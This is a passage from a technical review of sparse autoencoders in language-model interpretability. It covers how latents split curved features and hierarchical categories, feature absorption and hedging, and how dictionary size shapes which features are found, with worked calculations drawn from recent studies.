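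The types also divide a curve in different ways. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that the receptive field of a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is a half-space, meaning all the points on one side of a flat boundary. On a circle, this boundary cuts off a single arc, and the latent's own weights and threshold determine its length. A TopK latent is active only if its activation is among the k largest, so its receptive field also depends on the other latents. This receptive field is a union of pyramid-shaped regions. If only one latent is active at a time and all latents have equally strong encoder weights, each latent's arc on the circle ends halfway to each neighbour. Adding a latent between two others therefore shortens their arcs even if their weights stay the same.

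Budd and colleagues proved that the regions of a TopK dictionary form a higher-order power diagram. An ordinary power diagram assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, after giving each centre a fixed handicap or advantage. The higher-order version groups points by which K centres are nearest after the same adjustment. The encoder weights and offsets determine the centres and their handicaps, so someone could in principle choose the regions and work out the encoder from them.

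Hindupur and colleagues also note that a one-layer encoder restricts which sparse codes an SAE can produce. For example, reconstructing a circle exactly with ten latents, two of them active, would require each latent's activity to rise to a sharp corner at its centre. But a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ is a smooth wave, so a ReLU latent can produce only a wave with its lower part cut off, and its peak stays rounded.

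If each of ten identical ReLU latents is active only as far as the centres of its neighbours, two are active at a time, but the mean squared error is about 1% even with the best scaling. The reconstruction is exact if each latent is active over half the circle, but then five are active at once and the mean L1 penalty rises to 1.27. Four latents have the same mean penalty, and a ReLU encoder can produce their ideal activities exactly. So ten latents reach the low penalty in the table only with narrow receptive fields, which make a one-layer encoder less accurate.

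Budd and colleagues place SAEs between two older ways of summarising data. K-means clustering divides the data into cells and replaces each point with the average of its cell. The most accurate piecewise affine autoencoder also divides the data into cells, but fits separate principal components in each. On a circle divided into ten equal cells, k-means has a mean squared error of 3.2%, while fitting a separate line to each arc reduces the error to 0.02%.

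Ten latents with one active at a time also have an error of 3.2%, so they do hardly better than k-means. Changing the activity of a single latent moves the reconstruction towards or away from the centre of the circle, but the points of an arc differ mainly in their position along it. A second active latent lets the reconstruction move along the arc.

Budd and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 100 points from three clusters in a plane. The SAEs had lower errors than k-means but higher errors than a separate line fitted to each cluster. An SAE is less accurate than the separate lines because its regions have to share decoder directions. When each region is fitted separately, its coordinates have no connection with those of the next. An SAE latent adds the same direction wherever it is active, so a reader can give it one description that holds across many inputs.

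### More dimensions, many more directions

A circle lies in a plane, but a feature can occupy a subspace with more dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a lower bound on the number of directions that such a feature requires. The bound depends on four quantities:

- d, the dimension of the subspace that contains the feature
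- t, the length of the feature's vectors
- k, the largest number of directions that may combine to reconstruct one vector
- ε, the largest error allowed

They define the k-sparse covering number as the smallest number of directions such that every vector of the feature lies within ε of the span of at most k of them. The span of a set of directions is the set of all their weighted sums. They say the feature splits when the covering number is greater than k, because different vectors then need different subsets of the directions.

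If k is smaller than d, then

covering number ≥ C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C is a positive constant that does not depend on ε. If k is at least d, the number stops growing. Any d perpendicular directions in the subspace then reconstruct the feature with no error.

The proof compares areas on a sphere. The vectors of length t in the subspace form a sphere, and the span of any k directions intersects it in a lower-dimensional slice. The points within ε of this slice form a band that covers at most a constant times (ε/t)^(d − k) of the sphere's area. There are at most about N^k ways to choose k of the N directions, so there are at most about N^k bands. To cover a patch of fixed size with these bands, N^k must be at least a constant times (t/ε)^(d − k). Taking the k-th root gives the bound.

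The exponent for a feature that fills six dimensions depends strongly on how many directions may combine. The last column shows how much the bound grows when the allowed error is ten times smaller.

| Directions per vector (k) | Exponent | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100,000 times |
| 2 | 2 | 100 times |
| 3 | 1 | 10 times |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.6 times |
| 6 | none | six directions suffice |

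The theorem is less worrying than it looks for anyone who hopes to read a dictionary latent by latent, because it depends on a condition that Dalili and Mahdavi call local richness. The feature must include every vector of length t within some fixed angle of a central direction, so it must fill a solid patch of the sphere. The allowed error must also be small compared with the patch.

A circle meets this condition because an arc fills a patch of a one-dimensional sphere. The character count in Haiku doesn't meet it, because the count traces a single path through six dimensions and leaves nearly all of the surrounding sphere empty. With one latent active at a time, the number of latents needed to follow a path grows only in proportion to 1/ε, whatever the number of dimensions. The fifth-power growth in the table applies to a feature that can vary in five independent ways at a fixed length.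 The theorem supports the general point that sparsity forces splitting, but it doesn't explain the ten count latents or predict their number.

The theorem also allows negative coefficients, which SAEs do not. With a signed coefficient, a direction covers a line through the origin, which meets the circle at two opposite points. Five lines therefore give the same worst error, 0.31, as the ten latents in the example above. In general, the theorem's count for the circle is about half the number of latents an SAE needs. Forbidding negative coefficients cannot reduce the number of directions needed, so the lower bound still holds for SAEs.

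The other half of the theorem applies less directly to SAEs, because their coefficients can't be negative. With negative coefficients, two perpendicular directions are enough for a circle, but an SAE needs at least three latents, or four if it uses opposite pairs. TopK dictionaries seem to have learned such pairs on Dalili and Mahdavi's artificial data. With 64 latents active, they used about two latents for a one-dimensional feature and eight for a four-dimensional one.

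Real activation vectors also contain noise and several features. Dalili and Mahdavi extended the bound to this case by adding an allowance for noise and overlap to ε, which weakens the bound. In this version, k counts the directions used for the whole activation vector, and it must still be smaller than d. The extended bound therefore doesn't apply to a dictionary with 60 active latents per input unless the feature has more than 60 dimensions.

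In practice, the important number is how many of the active latents go to each feature, and nothing in an ordinary SAE fixes it. In Haiku, two or three latents are active at a time on a curve that bends through six dimensions, so training settled on fewer active latents than dimensions there. The bound shows what follows from such a small allocation, but it doesn't explain why training produced it.

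### Why an L1 penalty favors extra latents

Bhalla and colleagues proved that, with ideal codes, a small group of latents can reconstruct an entire curved feature, provided that the dictionary contains a suitable group and that its directions are close to perpendicular. But training might not find such a group. One possible reason is Dalili and Mahdavi's other main result, that under an L1 penalty an extra direction lowers the loss even when the existing ones can already reconstruct everything.

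The vector (4, 3) from the earlier example shows how this works. The dictionary again has the decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the penalty weight λ is 0.1. Dalili and Mahdavi count only half the squared error, so the loss is now

loss = ½‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1 × L1

The exact reconstruction has activities of 4 and 3 and a loss of 0.7, but slightly smaller activities give a lower loss. Lowering either activity by a small amount a reduces the penalty by 0.1a and adds a²/2 to the error, so the loss is lowest when a = 0.1. The optimal activities are therefore 3.9 and 2.9, with a loss of 0.69. This effect, called shrinkage, leaves a residual error of (0.1, 0.1).

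The two existing latents cannot lower the loss by reducing this residual, because a small increase in either one's activity adds exactly as much to the penalty as it removes from the error term. A new latent along the diagonal, with decoder direction (0.71, 0.71), points the same way as the residual. A small amount of activity in this latent reduces the error term by about 0.14 per unit and adds only 0.1 per unit to the penalty, so using it lowers the loss.

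Once the diagonal latent exists, the best solution uses it for much more than the residual. The best activities become about 0.94 for (1, 0), zero for (0, 1) and 4.18 for the diagonal, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52. The L1 penalty is like walking distance in a city, where a diagonal street shortens the route. For an exact reconstruction of (4, 3), the diagonal latent reduces the penalty from 7 to 5.24, close to the 5 of the composite latent in the earlier example.

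The same argument works in d dimensions. If the vector has a large enough component along each of d perpendicular directions, shrinkage leaves an error of λ along each one, so the residual has a length of λ√d. For small activity, a new latent along the residual removes λ√d of error per unit of activity and adds λ to the sparsity penalty. The ratio of error removed to penalty added is 1.4 in two dimensions and 2.4 in six.

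The new latent can lower the loss without pointing exactly along the residual. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that any direction in the subspace, except the original directions and their opposites, lowers the loss on some inputs. If a direction of length 1 has more than one nonzero coordinate, the absolute values of its coordinates add up to more than 1. When the signs of those coordinates match the residual's, the new latent reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. It can stay off on all other inputs, so the average loss falls.

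The guaranteed improvement is small. For the unit circle with four latents (two perpendicular directions and their opposites) and a penalty weight of 0.1, Dalili and Mahdavi's formula guarantees that adding a fifth latent on one diagonal will lower the average loss by at least 0.0002. The actual reduction, calculated using the best activities before and after the change, is about 0.0045, or roughly 4% of the loss.

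The result also implies that splitting can lower the loss in a dictionary of fixed size. Suppose the dictionary has a perpendicular set of latents for a feature and some spare latents that are exact copies of these. The copies leave the loss unchanged, but the loss falls if one of them turns even slightly towards the diagonal between the original directions. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that such a dictionary is therefore never at a local minimum. Duplicates can become separate fragments through small steps that each lower the loss, although training may not follow that path.

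The proof assumes that a single feature fills a whole sphere evenly, that the penalty weight is below t/√d, and that each input receives its optimal activities, regardless of what an encoder would compute. Dalili and Mahdavi again allow negative coefficients, but this matters less here, because a pair of opposite latents can replace one signed coefficient and the added latent needs only positive activity to produce the improvement. The assumption of optimal activities matters more. As the ten ReLU latents on the circle showed, an encoder may be unable to produce the activities that would make an extra latent worthwhile.

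Dalili and Mahdavi state that they have not shown the same preference for TopK dictionaries. These dictionaries do not penalize the size of the activities, so the shrinkage that the argument depends on does not occur. If the limit on active latents allows enough of them to reconstruct the feature exactly, an extra direction brings no benefit for that feature alone.

A penalty on the number of active latents, as in JumpReLU dictionaries, can still favor extra latents for a different reason. Suppose that, for points on the unit circle, the loss is the squared error plus 0.1 for each active latent. Exact reconstruction with two latents then gives a loss of 0.2. With ten latents in the dictionary, using only the nearest one always gives a lower loss, because the squared error stays below 0.1. With the best activities, the average loss falls from 0.17 with four latents to 0.13 with ten.

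Something similar may happen in a TopK dictionary, because all the features on an input compete for the same K places. If dividing the circle more finely lets one latent replace two on an input, it frees a place for another latent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the other features and on how many latents the dictionary can spare, so this is not a general proof.

The number of latents that together reconstruct a feature is thus an unreliable measure of the feature's complexity. *A Geometric View* supports this with artificial data, scoring how well groups of latents detect a concept, where 1 is a perfect score.

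*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares a concept at the edge of the data with one surrounded by other concepts. A single flat boundary can separate the concept at the edge, but the surrounded one needs several. One ReLU latent scored 0.41 on the surrounded concept, and seven together scored 0.89.

In some dictionaries, a single latent scored perfectly on the concept at the edge. In a dictionary whose directions fitted that concept badly, the best single latent scored only 0.48, while three together scored almost 1. The extra latents were needed because of the concept's position in one case and because of the dictionary in the other, and the number of latents alone would not have been enough to identify the cause.

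## Categories that split, and the gaps this can leave

Haiku's character count needs several latents because it lies on a curve, which a single direction cannot follow. A category can split even when the model represents it along one straight direction. One latent could exactly reproduce a straight direction for "starts with S", for example, but training may still spread it over many latents because the property occurs together with others. This can do more harm than tiling a curve, because a latent that looks like a detector for the category may stay off for some of its members.

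### Two yes/no features and a third latent

Suppose a model has two features, A and B, each either present or absent, with directions a and b. The activation vector is then 0, a, b or a + b. Two latents, one for each feature, reconstruct all four cases exactly. So do three latents, one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both, whose decoder direction is along a + b. At most one of these three is active at a time.

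Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, compare the two dictionaries. Writing p for the share of inputs on which something is present, the average numbers of active latents are:

L0 with two latents = p(A) + p(B)

L0 with three latents = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B)

The three-latent dictionary has the lower L0 if A and B ever occur together, so training for sparsity favors it when enough latents are available.

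They propose judging dictionaries instead by description length, the number of bits needed to send the activity of all the latents. Sending the activity of a yes/no latent that is active on a share p of inputs takes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. The third latent therefore adds to the description length. The table applies these formulas to two features, each present on 10% of inputs.

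| Inputs with both A and B | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

The combination justifies its own latent if its frequency is above a threshold just below 2.5%, where the correlation is about 0.16. Below that threshold, the third latent lowers L0 but lengthens the description. By this standard, a latent for "the" in physics texts is wasteful if "the" is about as common in physics as elsewhere.

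Both dictionaries convey exactly the same information, but the three-latent one needs more bits because the formula counts the bits for each latent separately, as if the activity of one gave no information about the others. In this dictionary, one active latent rules out the other two. Ayonrinde and colleagues defend counting separately on the grounds that a person should be able to understand each latent alone and add up the results. The extra bits therefore measure complication. The third latent is still accurate, since it is active exactly when A and B are both present.

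The paper estimates that a real dictionary of D latents needs at most L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits per token, where L0 is the number of active latents and B is the number of bits for the strength of one latent. An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for the raw activation vector. For the extreme case of a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, the paper gives 13,993 bits, apparently by multiplying two terms that the formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the ordinary SAE needs.

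Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs of many sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The latents with the shortest description looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Latents in sparser dictionaries looked like whole digits from the training set, and those in denser dictionaries looked like small fragments.

### When a combination may be the right answer

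SAEs have also learned combinations of features in toy networks whose features researchers chose. In one, every input has one of two features x₁ and x₂ and one of two features y₁ and y₂, much as an object has one shape and one color. The network stored the x features at opposite ends of one axis and the y features at opposite ends of another. SAEs trained on this plane mostly learned the four diagonal directions, each of which represents a pair such as x₁ and y₁, instead of the four individual features.

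Critics replied that this could count as a success. If both features in a pair always have the same strength, every activation vector lies on a diagonal, and the data contain no evidence that the vectors were built from two axes. This reply is convincing for that case, because an SAE learns only from the activation vectors.

It is weaker when the data do contain a trace of the original features. Suppose the two axes are perpendicular, the strengths vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, and the reconstruction is exact. The average L1 penalty is then 1.00 for the features and 0.94 for the diagonals, so the diagonals still have a small advantage. If three quarters of the inputs have only one feature, and so lie on the axes, the penalties become 0.63 for the features and 0.77 for the diagonals. In experiments with this mixture, SAEs found the original features more often, but not reliably,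 so training sometimes missed a solution that the loss should have favored.

### How a parent latent acquires exceptions

A hierarchy is the special case in which B never occurs without A. For example, the token "short" always starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child. A latent for "B alone" would never be active, so the divided dictionary needs only two latents, the same number as the undivided one.

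Chanin and colleagues demonstrated the effect with four artificial features along perpendicular directions. One was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, still on 5% of inputs. The latents for this pair changed, while the other two stayed correct.

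| Input | Activities if each feature keeps its latent | Activities after absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent only | parent 1, child 0 | parent 1, child 0 |
| Parent and child | parent 1, child 1 | parent 0, child 1.41 |

After absorption, the child latent's decoder direction points along the sum of the two features, so it alone reconstructs both. Its encoder still responds only to the child. The parent latent's decoder direction is still correct, but its encoder now subtracts the child's strength from the parent's, which gives 1 when only the parent is present and 0 when both are. The reconstruction is as good as before, while average L0 for the pair falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and the average L1 penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.27.

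Minimizing description length does not preserve the general latent either, at least in an ordinary dictionary. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. Separate latents for "animal" and "bird" take 0.755 bits, whereas mutually exclusive latents for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.573. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that a nested code, which gives information about birds only when an animal is present, takes slightly fewer, 0.569 bits. Keeping the general latent shortens the description only if the dictionary's design includes the hierarchy, as in Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries inside larger ones.

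### Why an optimal dictionary splits hierarchies

Dorrell proved that a dictionary with an L1 penalty cannot keep both "dog" and "labrador" at an optimum, and the proof covers this case. A small calculation shows why. If the two latents have perpendicular decoder directions and an input contains both features with strength 1, the activities add up to 2. If the labrador direction is then tilted slightly towards dog, so that the labrador latent supplies a tenth of the dog component, the dog latent can drop to 0.9 while the labrador latent needs an activity of 1.005. The reconstruction is still exact, but the activities now add up to 1.905. Further tilting lowers the total until the dog latent reaches zero and the total is 1.41.

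Training can move from the hierarchy to absorption in small steps that each lower the loss. The steps depend on "dog" being active whenever "labrador" is. If "labrador" were sometimes active alone, the tilted labrador latent would add an unwanted dog component, and the dog latent could not cancel it because its activation cannot be negative.

The same calculation helps explain partial absorption, in which the parent latent weakens but stays active. If the dog component varies in strength, the dog latent reaches zero on the weakest examples first and is still slightly active on the stronger ones. Toy experiments with varying strengths produced this pattern. The parent latent's activity was 0.2 when parent and child both had strength 1, and zero when the parent's strength fell to 0.75.

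Dorrell treats absorption as feature splitting with a leftover category. A dictionary can divide dogs into breeds such as labradors and poodles, or it can have latents for a few breeds plus one for dogs of any other breed. It is easy to mistake that last latent for a general dog latent with inexplicable gaps. As with other splitting, these gaps are not evidence that the model lacks a general dog feature.

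The theory's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and which latents exclude one another depends on the training text. The rule held for Dorrell's GPT-2 dictionary on the kind of web text it was trained on, but failed for some pairs of latents on French and German Wikipedia and on code. One latent that responds almost only to French loan words in English text was active across much of French Wikipedia, including whenever a certain grammatical latent was active. A latent's label may therefore fit one body of text but not another.

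An SAE can also have a low loss without having found the right features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activation vectors built from known features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports that 10,880 of the 16,384 features belong to hierarchies. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the vectors best but matched the known features poorly.

### The first-letter experiments

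Finding out whether a real model has the parent feature requires testing the model as well as the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues did this with an easily checked task, naming the first letter of a token. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few solved examples followed by a new token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activation vectors at that token and compared the probe with the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

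They scored both by F1, which combines precision (the share of a detector's positives that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). None of the dictionaries did as well as the probes. The letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall at low L0, and low precision and high recall at high L0.

The latent that misses "short" is from a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. It has an F1 of 0.81 for "starts with S", so someone who looked only at its strongest examples would have little reason to doubt the label. The latent that takes over on "short" has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

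The researchers next set latents to zero and measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. Some other property of the word could have been responsible, so they removed the S probe's direction from that latent and repeated the test. The effect was no longer significant. Gemma has the information that "short" starts with S and uses it to answer, so the gap is in the dictionary rather than in the model.

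To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues first made allowance for harmless splitting. A letter could have several main latents, as with capital and small L, provided that each extra one raised F1 by more than 0.03. A token counted as absorbed if it met all of these conditions:

- every main latent for its letter was off
- the probe still identified the letter
- the latent with the largest effect on the answer had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe
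- that latent's effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0

The absorption rate for a letter is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe identifies. The rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including L1 and TopK dictionaries trained for the study on smaller models.

The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it doesn't count partial absorption or cases where several latents share the missing information. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has moved the letter information to the position where the model gives its answer, so changes at the original token have little effect.

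### Later measurements

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adapted the measure to cover partial and shared absorption and to work at every layer. It applied this and seven other measures to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. A higher L0 again reduced absorption, and SAEs with an ordinary L1 penalty did worst.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) also used this benchmark to compare SAEs with skip transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. The absorption scores at two layers of Gemma-2-2B were 36.3 and 33.1 for SAEs and 28.6 and 25.0 for transcoders. The error margins were 13 to 20 points, so this is weak evidence of a difference, and the paper notes that there was no reason to expect one. It is also unclear how much such scores vary by chance. Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench and found several of its measures noisier than researchers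 had assumed, but left out absorption because that measure diagnoses one specific failure.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* gives more detailed figures for 36 of the SAEBench dictionaries. The absorption rate, averaged over the 26 letters, was 22% to 32% in TopK dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40. It was at most 2.4% in every TopK dictionary with an L0 of 160 or more.

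The same average never exceeded 7.8% for L1 dictionaries, which seems to contradict SAEBench. But at low L0, many of these dictionaries had no proper latent for the letter, so there was nothing for other latents to absorb. At similar L0, an L1 dictionary did do worse than a TopK dictionary. Its absorption rate was 12% at an L0 of 187, compared with 3% for the TopK dictionary at an L0 of 160. These rates pool the tokens of all letters, so letters with more tokens count more.

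Raising L0 reduces these gaps, but it can also make a latent too broad for its label. In the large TopK dictionaries, when a more specific latent was active, the letter's main latents were also active 41% of the time at an L0 of 40 and 99% of the time at an L0 of 640. At an L0 of 640, however, the first of those main latents was active on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters.

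The study also found that one latent can cover part of another's gap without representing a subcategory of it. In one TopK dictionary, the main S latent missed 682 tokens that start with S, and a single other latent accounted for 306 of them. That latent responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including in "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens start with S.

Absorption evidently does not require the strict hierarchy of the toy model. According to the paper, 99.99% of 7,067 absorbing latents similarly neither contained the parent latent nor were contained in it. This figure is less striking than it looks, because a latent counts as absorbing only if it is active where the parent latent is off. The better evidence is that about half of the tokens in the absorbing latents the researchers examined did not start with the letter.

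The parent latent can also be off for different reasons. In the toy model, the parent's encoder learns to subtract the child. In the sparsest TopK dictionaries, the parent's value before the selection step was still positive on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only a more specific latent was active. The parent was off on these tokens because other latents had higher values and filled all the available places.

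Absorption accounts for only 19% of the tokens missed by a letter's best-covering latent. Many of the others were not English, such as Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-". The researchers found that the model itself represents the first letter of these verbs weakly, which partly explains why the latent does not fire on them.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which one latent for fruit replaces separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. In its model, k children are active at once, and each differs from the shared parent direction by a vector of length α. Each active latent adds a penalty of λ, so separate latents for the children add kλ, while a single parent latent adds λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k. The total is therefore no higher with the parent alone when λ is at least α²k/(k − 1), which is 0.5 for two children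 with α = 0.5. These results are not directly comparable with those of Chanin and colleagues, who use "absorption" to mean that the general latent loses some of its cases.

### Reading the pieces back

A tiled quantity can be recovered from its latents. In the idealised example from Haiku, activities of 0.95 and 0.31 in two neighbouring latents correspond to a count of 47. The label "active from 35 to 55 characters" is correct on every line, so that latent alone gives an imprecise but correct answer. By contrast, the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short", so someone who looks only at that latent will wrongly conclude that the word does not start with S.

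The dictionary still contains the missing information, because the "short" latent adds the S direction to the reconstruction, but it is hard to know which latents to include. In the TopK dictionary with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Most responded to particular words or stems, often with their translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Labels based on these words don't indicate that the latents also carry information about spelling.

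Researchers found these latents using labelled examples, which are easy to produce for first letters. Dalili and Mahdavi have extended the test to other families of concepts, but it still needs known answers. Chanin and colleagues are most concerned about detectors for things like bias or deceptive behavior, where a missed case matters and a complete set of labelled examples is hard to obtain. A latent's label could be made accurate by listing every exception, but it would be long and complicated, and nobody could write it without those examples.

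## What changes as the dictionary grows

Larger dictionaries have more absorption, but smaller ones can have hedging, where a single latent mixes correlated features together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that this tends to happen when an SAE has fewer latents than the model has features.

### When the dictionary is too small

The simplest example has two features with perpendicular directions and an SAE with a single latent. Feature 1 is present on 25% of inputs. Feature 2 is present on 20% of those inputs and never appears without feature 1, just as every labrador is a dog. After training, the latent's direction contained a component of feature 2 about a quarter as large as its component of feature 1, whereas ideally it would represent only feature 1.

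A short calculation, which leaves out the offsets and the sparsity penalty, gives almost the same figure. Let θ be the angle between the latent's direction and feature 1. Feature 1 occurs alone on 20% of inputs and together with feature 2 on 5%, so the average squared length that the latent reconstructs is

0.20 cos²θ + 0.05(cos θ + sin θ)²

The error falls most when the latent tilts about 13° from feature 1 toward feature 2, so that its component of feature 2 is 0.24 times that of feature 1. This tilt lowers the mean squared error from 0.050 to 0.038. The reconstruction error therefore causes hedging, whereas the sparsity penalty causes absorption. Raising the L1 penalty did not help in this example, because the tilted latent is active on the same inputs as the untilted one.

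Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. The latent acquired a negative component of feature 2 when that feature was merely less likely in the presence of feature 1. When feature 2 was more likely, the latent mixed it in under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. Shi and colleagues add that a model can merge correlated features, so the dictionary is not always the cause of a mixed latent.

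To measure hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent's decoder direction had included a component of a missing feature, it should lose that component once the feature gets its own latent. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. In dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, hedging was by far the worst at 4,096 latents and below. It was lower in larger dictionaries but still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tested.

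In one case, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 came to respond to stylesheet links in web pages. Of the old latents, the one that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use.

Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off because their inner levels are small dictionaries, which reduce absorption but increase hedging. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues made these effects cancel by giving the inner levels less weight in the loss. In a toy example, an inner weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect dictionary. In a Gemma dictionary with five levels, weighting each level at about three quarters of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores, but the researchers do not expect one setting to work for every feature.

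### Where the extra latents go

In a larger dictionary, a further latent can represent a feature that the dictionary has missed, or it can divide one that the dictionary already covers. Michaud and colleagues treat this as a budgeting problem. With N latents to spend, the best dictionary minimizes

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …  subject to  n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss on feature i with nᵢ latents. The losses add up this way only if each latent serves a single feature and different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The researchers acknowledge that absorption and superposition violate these assumptions.

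Suppose first that every feature is either present or absent. One latent can then reconstruct a feature fully, so a second brings no benefit. The best dictionary of N latents gives one to each of the N most frequent features, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents represents ten times as many features.

Dividing a feature manifold more finely may keep lowering the loss. In the model, the loss on such a feature is L(n) = n^(−β), where n is the number of latents representing it. When β is small, the loss falls slowly over a very long range. With β = 0.05, for example, ten times as many latents reduce the loss on a feature by only 11%. Another assumption of the model is that feature frequencies follow a power law, with the i-th most common feature present on a share of inputs proportional to i^(−(1+α)).

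In the best allocation, one more latent must lower the total loss by the same amount wherever it goes. For feature i, this gain is about βpᵢnᵢ^(−(1+β)). Setting the gains equal for all features gives

nᵢ = K × i^(−γ), where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

and K is a constant. Let D be the rank of the last feature that gets a whole latent, so that D is also the number of features the dictionary discovers. Since that feature gets one latent, K = D^γ. Adding up all the latents gives

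N ≈ D^γ × (1 + 2^(−γ) + 3^(−γ) + … + D^(−γ))

The outcome depends on whether the sum in brackets keeps growing. If β is greater than α, then γ is below 1 and the sum grows roughly as D^(1−γ)/(1 − γ). N is then about D/(1 − γ), so the number of discovered features stays a fixed share of the number of latents.

If β is less than α, then γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. N is then proportional to D^γ, so D grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). Additional latents keep going to the most common features, and the number of features discovered falls further behind the number of latents.

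With α = 0.6 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 1.05/1.6, or about 0.66. Multiplying the number of latents by 10 then multiplies the number of features found by about 4.5. The table compares this with a case where tiling quickly stops helping. The figures follow from the equations above.

| Latents | Features found, α = 0.6 and β = 0.05 | Features found, α = 0.6 and β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4,700 | 470,000 |
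| 10 million | 21,000 | 4.7 million |
| 100 million | 97,000 | 47 million |

In the middle column, the most common feature alone takes up about 40% of the latents. This can't be detected from a smooth scaling curve, because the loss falls as a power of N in both regimes, with the smaller of α and β as the exponent.

A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the manifold.

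The most common feature occurs about five billion times as often as the three-millionth most common. The 97-millionth latent on its manifold makes a tiny improvement on a very large number of inputs, while a first latent for the three-millionth feature makes a large improvement on very few. If β is 0.05, the two total gains are almost equal.

Someone who searches the dictionary for a rare feature will not find it, because the latent that could have represented it instead represents a slightly finer division of something common. This is a problem even if all 97 million latents describe the manifold correctly.

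### How many latents one feature can take up

Whether real dictionaries behave this way depends on how long further tiling keeps reducing the loss, so Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. On the circle, going from 4 latents to 8 and then to 24 reduced the L1 penalty only by the small amounts that the circle calculation predicts. Hollow spheres in more dimensions could use far more latents, and on the higher-dimensional ones the loss was still falling at 10,000. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, the measured β was about 0.05.

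The result was very different when the points also varied in length. They filled the region between radius 0.5 and radius 2, so the feature varied in strength as well as direction. The loss then stopped improving at about 2d latents, where d is the dimension of the space containing the feature. This is just enough for one latent in each direction along each axis. JumpReLU dictionaries plateaued as early as ReLU ones.

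The encoder is probably why fine tiling works badly once strength varies. Suppose a latent switches on when the component of the input along its direction exceeds 0.45. For points at radius 0.5, it is active within 26° of its direction, a fairly narrow tile. At radius 2, it is active within 77°, which covers most of a hemisphere. A fixed threshold therefore cannot give a latent a narrow receptive field at every strength.

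Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument that manifolds do not ruin real dictionaries, because features in language models probably vary in strength. They are less sure about manifolds that ripple through many extra dimensions, such as the one for character count in Haiku. In that one case, though, the tiling stayed about the same across three dictionary sizes.

They also tried to estimate α, with less success. In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, they ranked the latents by activation frequency, which fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. They took this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, well above the β of 0.05 for hollow spheres. This seems to be a mistake, because frequency in their model falls with a slope of −(1 + α). The measured slopes therefore give a negative α, which would put the dictionaries in the harmless regime. Neither reading deserves much weight,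 since tiling and absorption also change how often latents are active. A more speculative estimate, from the scaling laws of language models, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34.

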